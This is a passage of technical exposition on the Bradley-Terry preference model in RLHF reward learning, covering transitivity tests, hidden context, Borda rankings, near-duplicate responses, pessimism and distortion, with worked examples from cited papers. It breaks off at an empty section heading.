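Under Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer, however many options there are. If a judge picks A three times as often as B from a list of ten responses, the judge also picks A three times as often as B when they are the only two. Hamilton and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from this axiom. They define each response's strength as the probability that the judge picks it from the full list. By the axiom, the probability of picking A from any shorter list that includes it is A's strength divided by the total strength of the responses on that list. With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Luce pictured people narrowing down a large set before making a final choice. He argued that how they narrow it down makes no difference in simple decisions, but he expected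 it to matter in complex ones.

Another derivation starts, as Thurstone's did, from impressions of a response that fluctuate around a fixed value, here called its utility, u. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, then the difference between two of them follows a distribution whose cumulative curve is the sigmoid. The probability that A seems better than B is therefore sigmoid(u_A − u_B).

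Thurstone assumed normal errors instead. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh that errors are normal if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and usually follow the Gumbel curve if it is the strongest of them. The two assumptions give similar predictions for moderate preferences. If judges prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, Gumbel errors imply that they prefer A to C 90% of the time, and normal errors imply 91%. The difference grows for lopsided pairs. If both preferences were 95%, C would beat A about once in 360 comparisons under Gumbel errors and once in 2,000 under normal errors.

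AI researchers often add a parameter for how reliably people follow their own utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual version, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β·u), where u is the option's utility and β is the choice sharpness. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when it is large, the person almost always picks the option with the higher utility. The Bradley-Terry score then equals β times the utility. If β is the same for every comparison, it only changes the scale of the scores.

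The maximum-entropy derivation makes no psychological assumptions. It starts from the number of comparisons that each response won. Many sets of pairwise probabilities would produce those totals on average, and the Bradley-Terry model is the set with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds the least information beyond the totals. This supports using the model to summarize win rates, but gives no reason to think that people choose according to it. For example, each move in rock-paper-scissors wins half its games against the other two, so the maximum-entropy probabilities are 50% for every pairing, even though rock never beats paper. Luce himself doubted that the entropy principle applied to human choice.

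### Testing whether a score exists

Any model in which the probability of preferring A to B rises with the difference between their scores implies strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if judges prefer A to B at least half the time, and B to C at least half the time, they prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. If the rates are 70% and 60%, judges must prefer A to C at least 70% of the time.

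The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than strong stochastic transitivity because it fixes the third rate exactly. Under the model the odds multiply, so preferences of 70% and 60%, with odds of 7/3 and 3/2, give odds of 3.5, or a preference of about 78%. A true rate of 72% would satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but contradict the model. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the model can be derived from the multiplication of odds alone.

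Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives an exact test. Write L(A, B) for the log-odds that judges prefer A to B. For three responses, the condition is

L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = 0

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general version. If the comparisons link all the responses and no probability is 0 or 1, scores that reproduce every probability exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle. If scores exist, the sum must be zero because the scores cancel, as in (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Conversely, if every cycle sums to zero, we can set one response's score to 0 and find any other score by adding log-odds along a chain of comparisons, since all chains to the same response give the same answer.

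Rock-paper-scissors fails the test. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives a version in which each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3. Each log-odds is log 2, or 0.69, so the sum around the cycle is 2.08. In the real game, the wins are certain and the log-odds are infinite.

Choices can also rule out a Bradley-Terry score without forming a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. Everyone can agree that the order is A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to about 1.6 instead of the required zero. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) consider a requirement that is easier to meet, that the response the majority prefers in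 each pair gets the higher score. They prove that, without ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent every set of pairwise probabilities among three or more responses, because it has too few parameters. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free scores, since adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

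| Responses to one prompt | Free scores | Pairwise probabilities | Conditions the probabilities must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 9 | 8 | 36 | 28 |
| 100 | 99 | 4,950 | 4,851 |

When a prompt has only two responses, one score gap can reproduce any preference rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the prompt can't fail the test. A dataset with one pair per prompt therefore can't be used to check the assumption directly. During training, however, the policy may write a hundred responses to the same prompt, and the reward model ranks all of them as if the conditions held.

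### Red buses, blue buses and edited answers

The standard objection to Luce's axiom involves a commuter who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus that is identical apart from its colour. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so the two buses should split the old bus trips, leaving the car at 50% and each bus at 25%. But the axiom keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at 1 to 1. Since the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts that each option gets a third of the trips, so driving falls from 50% to 33%.

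The objection applies directly to data in which judges pick the best of several responses, as in the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. It doesn't yet affect pairwise judgements, because the commuter is indifferent in all three pairings, so three equal scores fit the choices perfectly.

A small change makes it a problem for pairs as well. Suppose the second draft of an answer only corrects a spelling mistake in the first, and judges prefer it 95% of the time. Each draft wins half the time against a completely different answer. The log-odds around this cycle are 2.94, 0 and 0, so no scores fit. Strong stochastic transitivity fails too, because it would require the corrected draft to beat the other answer at least 95% of the time. In terms of noise, the errors are not independent. Whatever a judge likes or dislikes about the first draft is also in the second, so it cancels when the judge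 compares the two drafts, but not when the judge compares either of them with the other answer.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a related condition by looking at how the dataset arises. They ask what happens if, for a given prompt, one process generates the winning responses and another generates the losing ones, independently of each other. In that case the Bradley-Terry model holds automatically, and the score is

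r(x, y) = log[ p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) ]

where p₊ is the probability of the response among winners and p₋ its probability among losers. Suppose A makes up 30% of the winners and 10% of the losers, while B makes up 20% of each. A record in which A beats B then has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and one in which B beats A has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The odds are 3 to 1, which is also the ratio of A's strength (0.3/0.1) to B's (0.2/0.2).

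Conversely, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers would show the same preferences, but the actual dataset may not have this independence. In the usual procedure, a policy writes two responses and a judge picks one, so whether a response is recorded as the winner or the loser depends on the other response. This generally makes winners and losers dependent, even if the judge follows the model exactly. Dependence in a dataset is therefore a reason to check the model, but it does not prove that the model fails.

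Pukdee and colleagues single out pairs in which someone edited the loser to produce the winner. Meta collected pairs like this for Llama 3, and the spelling example shows how they can cause problems. Developers can also guarantee independence by using a "good" generator for all the winners and a "bad" one for all the losers. The model then fits, but its scores describe the difference between the two generators. Whether the scores also describe human preferences depends on how well the developers chose the generators.

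### Judges with limited attention

Xing's paper is about judges who have too little time to examine both responses properly. A fluent answer may contain a subtle error that matters a great deal but is hard to spot. Xing supposes that for each pair

log-odds = η + β × (considered value of A − considered value of B)

The considered value of a response is what the judge would think of it after weighing all the relevant evidence. The choice sharpness β now measures how much of the difference in considered value between two responses the judge perceives, and it can vary from pair to pair. The term η covers biases unrelated to this difference, such as a habit of picking the first response shown. The Bradley-Terry model holds if β is constant and η is zero. If β varies, the log-odds generally don't sum to zero around a cycle of comparisons.

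In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0. The table uses one of the settings for which the paper reports the result, with η at zero throughout.

| Comparison | Difference in considered value | β | Log-odds | Judges who prefer the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

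The majority picks the better response in every pair. But if the dataset contains each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit scores C at 0, A at 0.98 and B at 1.11, which puts B above A. The fitted model has to reproduce each response's total wins, and A wins 60% of its comparisons while B wins 64%. B ranks first because judges can easily see that it is better than C. A policy trained on these scores would learn to write B, although most judges who compared the two correctly preferred A.

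More comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking. Xing proves that any values whose order agrees with the majorities can explain the data, given suitable values of β for each pair. If η can also vary freely, any values can explain the data. Separating the causes requires evidence beyond these choices, such as how long judges took or what they choose when they have more help. When attention is low but known, more judgements help, though slowly. If β falls to a tenth of its former value, it takes roughly a hundred times as many judgements to determine which response is better.

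Even if the choices pass the cycle test, the scores may not match the judges' considered values. If judges consistently favour short answers, each short answer in effect gets a fixed bonus. These bonuses cancel around every cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model still fits perfectly, but its scores can rank a short, mediocre answer above a long, good one.

Xing also applied the cycle test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling noise alone was expected to produce 2.5%, so the misfit is real but small. Xing warns that the votes pool many people and prompts, which can produce cycles even when voters pay attention.

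### Cycles in one judge and cycles in a crowd

Even one person's preferences can form a cycle. A judge might compare responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and pick whichever is better on at least two of the three. Suppose three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on clarity; and C, A, B on brevity. The judge then picks A over B, B over C and C over A. No single score can fit all three choices, however much data we collect from this judge.

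The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet found that a crowd's preferences can also form a cycle when every member is perfectly consistent. If three equal groups of judges each hold one of the rankings given by the three criteria, two thirds of the crowd prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The pooled figures are identical to those of softened rock-paper-scissors, but here each group has a score that fits its own choices. Without the judges' identities, we can't tell from pooled records whether a cycle comes from individuals or from the mixture.

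Pooling judges can break the Bradley-Terry model even when nobody disagrees about the order. Dong and colleagues average the choice probabilities of judges who each follow the model with their own utilities. Suppose half of the judges score A, B and C at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half see no difference and pick at random. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. The model then predicts that they prefer A to C 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%.

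Liu and colleagues calculate how likely majority cycles are. They assume that every judge has a strict ranking of all the responses and that the judges' rankings are independent. In the simplest version, every possible ranking is equally likely. With at least three judges, the probability of at least one cycle is then

P(cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁·e^(−c₂·n)

where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, while the number of judges stays fixed. Dong and colleagues cite this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, which it is not. Adding judges has a much smaller effect. With three responses and equally likely rankings, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% for three judges and rises only to about 8.8% for a very large number. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when judges and responses multiply together.

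Assuming that all rankings are equally likely is unrealistic, because it means that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for the ranking process behind the Plackett-Luce model, in which each response has a weight and judges tend to rank responses with larger weights higher. The weights must stay within fixed limits as responses are added, so no response can become overwhelmingly better than the rest.

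But in that process, the expected share of judges who prefer A to B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, so the population as a whole follows the Bradley-Terry model. The cycles come from asking only a few people. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, they become rare as the panel grows. The theorem also counts a single cycle anywhere as a failure, and a hundred responses contain 161,700 groups of three where one could occur. It shows that a small panel's majorities will almost certainly be inconsistent somewhere in a large set of responses, but not that a large population's underlying preferences are cyclic or that a reward model would get many pairs wrong.

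### What an even split can mean

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses, A and B, have the same score if judges choose each 50% of the time. The judges may find them equally good. But half may strongly prefer A and the other half B, the judges may be unable to compare the two, or, as Xing emphasises, one response may be much better in a way that nobody has noticed.

Philosophers distinguish options that cannot be compared from options that are equal. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal. The classic example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying home with his elderly mother. The usual way to detect such cases is the small-improvement test. If two options are equal, any improvement to one makes it preferable. So if the student could contribute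 slightly more to the war effort and still had no preference, the options were not equal.

For responses, the test compares a slightly improved version of A with both A and B. If A and B have equal scores, the improved version must beat B as often as it beats A. Asking the same judge again gives more evidence.

| Why judges split evenly between A and B | The same judge, asked again | The improved A against B |
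|---|---|---|
| The two are equally good | Chooses at random | Wins as often as it does against A |
| Judges disagree with one another | Usually makes the same choice | Gains little if most judges feel strongly |
| Nobody notices an important difference | May choose differently with more time or help | May gain little until judges notice the difference |
| The judge can't compare them | May pick either, even with more time | Gains little |

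Ordinary preference datasets contain neither repeated questions nor deliberately improved versions, so all four cases look the same. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that data collection generally forces people to state a preference and doesn't let them say that two options are incomparable. A fully rational person who has to choose may then appear to be making mistakes. Christiano and colleagues' judges could say that two clips were incomparable, but the team dropped those pairs, so the reward model still scored such clips as if they were comparable.

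### Values without a common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a better questionnaire would not solve the problem. A utility function can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences are complete, which means that for any two options the person prefers one or is indifferent. But people form preferences by weighing reasons and values, and for some values there may be no fact about how much of one makes up for a given loss of another, as when honesty and kindness conflict in an answer to a grieving person. A single score would then misrepresent the preferences of even one careful, well-informed judge. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with several scores, a numerical range, or an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked.

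Some philosophers deny that such cases exist. They think one option is better or the two are equal, and we just can't tell which. If they are right, a correct score exists and the judge's hesitation is a kind of noise. Wang reports that most philosophers working on the subject disagree. They think Sartre's student would still face a hard choice if he knew exactly how much each option would achieve.

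A more practical reply is that a system has to act. A language model must produce some response, and declining to answer or asking the user a question is also a response, which may be better or worse than the others. Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Wang describes planning software that combines safety, comfort and progress into one weighted sum, with weights engineers set by running test scenarios. Nobody claims the weights are ethically correct, but the car needs a trajectory at every moment.

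One alternative is to discard only the options that are worse than another option in every respect and let people choose among the rest. Researchers who simulated rules for allocating donated livers identified the rules that no other rule beat on every measure, such as total deaths and fairness between regions, and left the choice among them to policymakers. This works when somebody is available to decide, which is rarely the case while a language model is writing an answer.

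But having to choose doesn't show that the values share a scale. People with no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona can toss a coin, and a model could pick at random among responses it can't rank. Wang thinks this is fine for a holiday but seems wrong for a choice like the student's, which calls for deliberation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks in which people will trade their values off against each other. Summarising a Reddit post is plausibly such a task, since most readers will give up some detail for brevity. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the preference score with standards for how a good assistant should behave, agreed by the people it affects.

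## Theory: what the loss learns when no single score fits

### The closest model, pair by pair

When people's choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the loss still gives the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones. To see what "closest" means here, take one pair. Suppose people prefer the first response with probability p and the model predicts q. The average loss on that pair is

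−p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p, q)

H(p) is the loss of a model that predicts p exactly, so no change in the scores can reduce it. The other term is

KL(p, q) = p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the KL divergence again, applied to a choice between two outcomes instead of to a policy. It is zero when q equals p, and an error of the same size adds more to the loss near certainty. Predicting 90% when the truth is 99% adds 0.071, but predicting 59% when the truth is 50% adds only 0.016.

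Pukdee and colleagues prove that the whole loss is a constant plus an average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. To check this by simulation, they altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the closest scores the same. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the trained models approached those closest scores. But with the largest dataset, the models' predicted probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the data fit the model.

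Because of the weights, the choice of pairs affects the fitted scores. In the softened rock-paper-scissors example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If judges compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits those two pairs perfectly, with a gap of log 2 in each, but predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true rate is one in three. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to show that the result of RLHF depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, even when people's preferences stay the same.

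### Why the ranking follows average win rates

A short proof shows that, under some conditions, the best-fitting scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival.

Compare a response y with a rival z, and let s be the model's probability that y wins, sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)). Each win for y pushes its score up with strength 1 − s, and each loss pushes it down with strength s. If y really wins with probability P(y over z), the net push is

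P(y over z)·(1 − s) − (1 − P(y over z))·s = P(y over z) − s

At the minimum of the loss, the pushes on each score must cancel out when averaged over rivals:

average over z of P(y over z) = average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of sigmoid(t − r(z)) over rivals z. Because f is the same for every response and always rises with t, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

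The proof needs three conditions:

- The data are unlimited, so the observed win rates equal the true probabilities.
- Each response has its own free score, so the pushes on each one can cancel separately. In a neural network the scores share weights, and the ranking can then depart from the Borda order, sometimes badly enough to reverse a unanimous preference.
- Both responses in every pair come from one distribution, so f is the same for all of them. The cycle above breaks this condition when nobody compares A with C.

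The loss must also have a finite minimum. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) guarantee one in *Distributional Preference Learning* by adding a penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds another increasing term to f, so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

The balance between actual and predicted wins goes back to Zermelo's work on chess. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), Zermelo and several later authors assumed that choices followed the Bradley-Terry model. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues came closest to the general version, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF.

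Training a policy to its optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of the response with the highest Borda score by the largest factor. In a first round of RLHF, the responses that each one is compared with usually come from the starting policy, so the ranking depends on what that policy tends to write as well as on what people like.

### Five judges and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five judges. From best to worst, two rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If every judge compares every pair, red wins 7 comparisons (2 against blue and 5 against green), blue wins 6 and green wins 2.

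To fit the model, set red's strength to 1 and call the other strengths b for blue and g for green. Each colour's predicted wins must equal its actual wins. For red and blue this means

5·[ 1/(1 + b) + 1/(1 + g) ] = 7

5·[ b/(b + 1) + b/(b + g) ] = 6

Green's equation then holds automatically, because the wins always add up to 15. The solution is b = 0.74 and g = 0.21, which gives scores of 0 for red, −0.31 for blue and −1.55 for green.

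| Pair | Judges who prefer the first colour | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red and green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue and green | 60% | 78% |

The model gets red's total right, since 40 + 100 and 58 + 82 are both 140, but its probability for every individual pair is wrong. It gives red a 58% chance against blue, although 60% of the judges prefer blue. The majorities contain no cycle, so scores can rank blue first, red second and green third, but their loss is slightly higher. The fitted scores have an average loss of 0.560, and any scores that don't put red above blue have a loss of at least 0.565.

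Without green, blue beats red 60% of the time and gets the higher score. Adding green puts red first, even though no one has changed their mind about red and blue. If red and blue appear equally often, this happens only when green appears more than half as often as either of them.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the result is wrong, because blue is the first choice of most judges and beats both other colours. One argument for red is that no judge ranks it last, while two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda rule favours this kind of compromise, and report the standard criticism that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones.

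Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three judges who favour blue claimed to rank the colours blue, green, red, blue would come first with 6 wins, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4.

### Hidden context

The reward model in the colour example has no input for which judge made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information hidden context, meaning anything that affects the judgement but is not an input to the reward model. It could also be the criterion the judge applied, the day of the week, or a passing error of judgement. In their theory, a response y has utility u(y, z) in context z, and the judge picks the response with the higher utility in that context. The reward model is trained only on the choices, averaged over contexts. The Borda result still holds, so the question is when the Borda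 ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility.

The learned score can rank answers differently from average utility when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer answers about something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose that mentioning it lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses four comparisons out of five.

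Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if hidden context affects every response in the same way. More precisely, each response's utility in a given context deviates from its average utility, and these deviations must be independent across responses, follow the same distribution, and be able to differ by small amounts. Normally distributed errors of judgement satisfy this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because income affects the value of one answer far more than that of the others.

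The rankings can differ even when every majority prefers the response with the higher average utility. In another of their examples, A has a utility of 10 for 60% of judges and 0 for the rest. B has a utility of 3 for 90% of judges, including everyone who likes A, and 1 for the rest. C has a utility of 2 for everyone.

| Response | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
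|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

The reward model ranks B first, although A has more than twice B's average utility and beats both B and C. B ranks first because it beats C more reliably than A does.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda score replaces each judge's utility for a response with the response's percentile in that judge's ranking. A judge's favourite response counts the same whether it is slightly better than the others or life-changing. If average utility is the goal, the reward model therefore gives too little weight to the low-income students. They add that giving full weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

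### Why comparisons can't always reveal the average

A better algorithm would not solve the problem in general. Suppose everyone gives A a utility of 0, and consider two possible populations:

| Population | B's utility for half the judges | B's utility for the other half | B's average utility | B's win rate against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

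B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but the comparisons look identical however many we collect. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons alone must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no such algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility.

Their judges always pick the response with the higher utility. Noisy judges reveal more, because they make the opposite choice less often when they care more. But Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the problem remains when every judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Even with two judges and two responses, any algorithm's error in the average scores can be arbitrarily large. The sigmoid flattens at large score gaps, so strong preferences are hard to tell apart. A judge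 with a score gap of 10 picks the better response 99.995% of the time, and a judge with a gap of 100 picks it practically always. If the other judge has a gap of −1, the average gap is 4.5 in the first case and 49.5 in the second, but the pooled win rates differ by only about 0.002 percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues describe results in which, if preferences have a suitable structure, two comparisons from each judge or choices of the best of three responses reveal information that single comparisons can't. The time a judge takes to decide may also carry information about how strong a preference is.

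### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda score depends on which rivals are in the dataset, so adding copies of a response can change the ranking. Suppose we add three shades of red to the colour example, and no judge can tell them from the original. Each colour now has five rivals. Each red wins half its comparisons with the other three reds, 40% of those with blue and all of those with green, an average of 58%. Blue wins 60% against every rival, so it now ranks first, even though the copies add no information about what the judges like.

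Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model's responses to one prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each with many paraphrases. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but deciding which paraphrases to merge is harder.

Procaccia and colleagues define a method as robust to near-duplicates if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two nearly equal rewards and barely changes the other rewards. They prove that the standard loss fails this test, even with a penalty on large scores. Their alternative gives each response a weight w:

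weighted loss = − sum over pairs of w(y)·w(z)·P(y over z)·log sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) + penalty on large scores

The sum includes each pair in both orders. Every possible response is a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and the weight of y is the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other response in the dataset. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this on a square with sides of length 1. They start with responses at three corners, then add a fourth response close to one of them.

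| Position of the response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate | none | 0.395 |

The two similar responses together have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that one of them had alone. In the colour example, the four reds would share the weight of a single red, so red would stay ahead of blue if the three colours started with equal weights.

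Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model. The model also played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard loss, romance received the highest average reward at first, but art overtook it when the researchers added near-duplicates. Under the weighted loss, the rewards hardly changed. The researchers designed the case to show the problem, and they say it can't be used to judge how common the problem is in practice.

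The weighted loss also requires a measure of similarity between answers, and the proof assumes that people's preferences differ only slightly between answers that are close under this measure. A poor measure could break this assumption, because it would treat two answers that differ only by a "not" as near-duplicates even though they could have opposite meanings.

### Labels reduced to a majority vote

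When several judges compare the same pair, some developers keep only the majority's choice. Every preference probability then becomes 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority vote. The loss now ranks responses by this share, which is known as the Copeland rule. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a response that beats every other by majority vote then always ranks first.

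In the colour example, blue now has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue ranks first. In the example with utilities of 10, 3 and 2, the ranking becomes A, B, C, which matches average utility. But the Pell Grant answer still loses, because the majority against it counts as if it were unanimous.

Majority voting also discards the size of each majority. A 60% preference and a 100% preference produce the same label, so the score gaps no longer reflect how often people would choose each response. If the majorities contain no cycle, a single ranking agrees with every label, so only a penalty or early stopping keeps the scores finite.

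Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often works this way already, because developers usually pay for only one judgement per pair. They prove that if every pair of responses has exactly one judgement, a response that wins all its recorded comparisons ranks first. They suggest that this explains why RLHF works well in practice.

However, the "majority" in this theorem is a single judge's choice, which may not match the population's. Suppose a different randomly chosen judge compares each pair of colours. Red always beats green, while blue beats red with probability 60% and green with probability 60%. Most judges therefore prefer blue in each of its comparisons, but blue wins both only 36% of the time, while red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the judgements form a cycle and the three colours tie. A network that pools single judgements across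 many similar prompts would probably move back towards the Borda ranking, because it would learn the average rates of choice.

### Learning from limited comparisons

With limited data, the learned scores also contain sampling error. A model still orders two responses correctly if the error in its estimate of the gap between their scores is smaller than the true gap. Accuracy therefore depends on how large the true gaps typically are and how precisely the comparisons determine them.

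The precision of an estimated score gap depends on how the comparisons connect the responses. Suppose two responses have a true score gap of 0.5 and judges compare them 100 times. The standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.2, so the estimate puts the better response first about 99% of the time. Now suppose the same two responses are at opposite ends of a chain of ten, and judges compare only neighbours, 100 times per pair. The errors of nine estimated gaps accumulate, and the standard error rises to 0.6. The estimate then puts the better response first only about 80% of the time, despite nine times as many judgements.

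Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks. Take two score functions that the network could learn. They may predict nearly the same gaps for every pair in the training data but disagree about the responses on which we plan to use the model. The data then can't tell us which is right. Connectivity measures the worst such case:

connectivity = smallest value of (average squared difference in gaps on training pairs) / (variance of the difference in scores on test responses)

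The minimum runs over all pairs of score functions that the network can represent. If true scores exist and the network can represent them, then for any threshold k

share of test pairs in the right order ≥ (share with a true gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity)

C is larger for more flexible networks and falls as the number of comparisons grows. Halving the connectivity doubles the second term, and halving k quadruples it. Close pairs therefore need much more data.

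In simulations, low connectivity consistently came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Connectivity was low when the rejected responses were nearly all bad or nearly all good. Choosing rejected responses to raise connectivity helped only when the true gaps were large enough.

The researchers also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus on safety, UltraFeedback covers general instructions, and SHP comes from Reddit. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback test set, in which another reward model had chosen the better responses.

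| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP's higher connectivity may explain why it did better than the two safety datasets despite its smaller gaps. The evidence is weak, though, because PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity, and the test questions also came from SHP.

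### Why pessimism helps

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be unsuitable for policy training, because training favours the responses with the highest scores. Suppose one good response beats a standard answer in 300 of 400 comparisons. Twenty other responses are only as good as the standard answer, and judges have compared each one with it three times. The chance that at least one of the twenty wins all three comparisons is 93%. A response that does so has an infinite best-fitting score, so a policy that maximises the score will choose it over the better response.

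In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Maximum likelihood then recovers the reward as the data grow, but a policy that maximises the estimated reward can do badly. They recommend choosing the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all reward functions consistent with the data. If the comparisons cover the responses of a good policy well, this method finds one nearly as good.

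In the example, a pessimist would score each response by a cautious estimate of its win rate, such as the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. This lower bound is 37% for the response that won three out of three comparisons and 71% for the one that won 300 out of 400, so the response with 300 wins ranks higher.

The KL penalty has a similar effect when the comparisons come from the starting policy. But it penalises any move away from that policy, including moves towards responses that judges have compared many times. Pessimism has a drawback too, since a pessimistic policy passes over excellent responses that few judges have compared. Finding those responses requires collecting new comparisons of them.

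## Theory: how well one score serves people who disagree

When people disagree, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their average win rates, which can put a less useful response first. To find out how much users can lose this way, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, borrow a measure from voting theory called distortion:

distortion = largest possible value of (best achievable average utility) / (average utility under the trained policy)

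The largest value is taken over all populations of users. Each user assigns every response a utility u between 0 and 1, and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user prefers A to B) = sigmoid( β · (u(A) − u(B)) )

The choice sharpness β is the same for all users. At β = 4.6, a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time. A distortion of 1 means no utility is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that in some population, users get half the utility they could have had. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so the loss doesn't come from sampling error.

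### Why some loss is unavoidable

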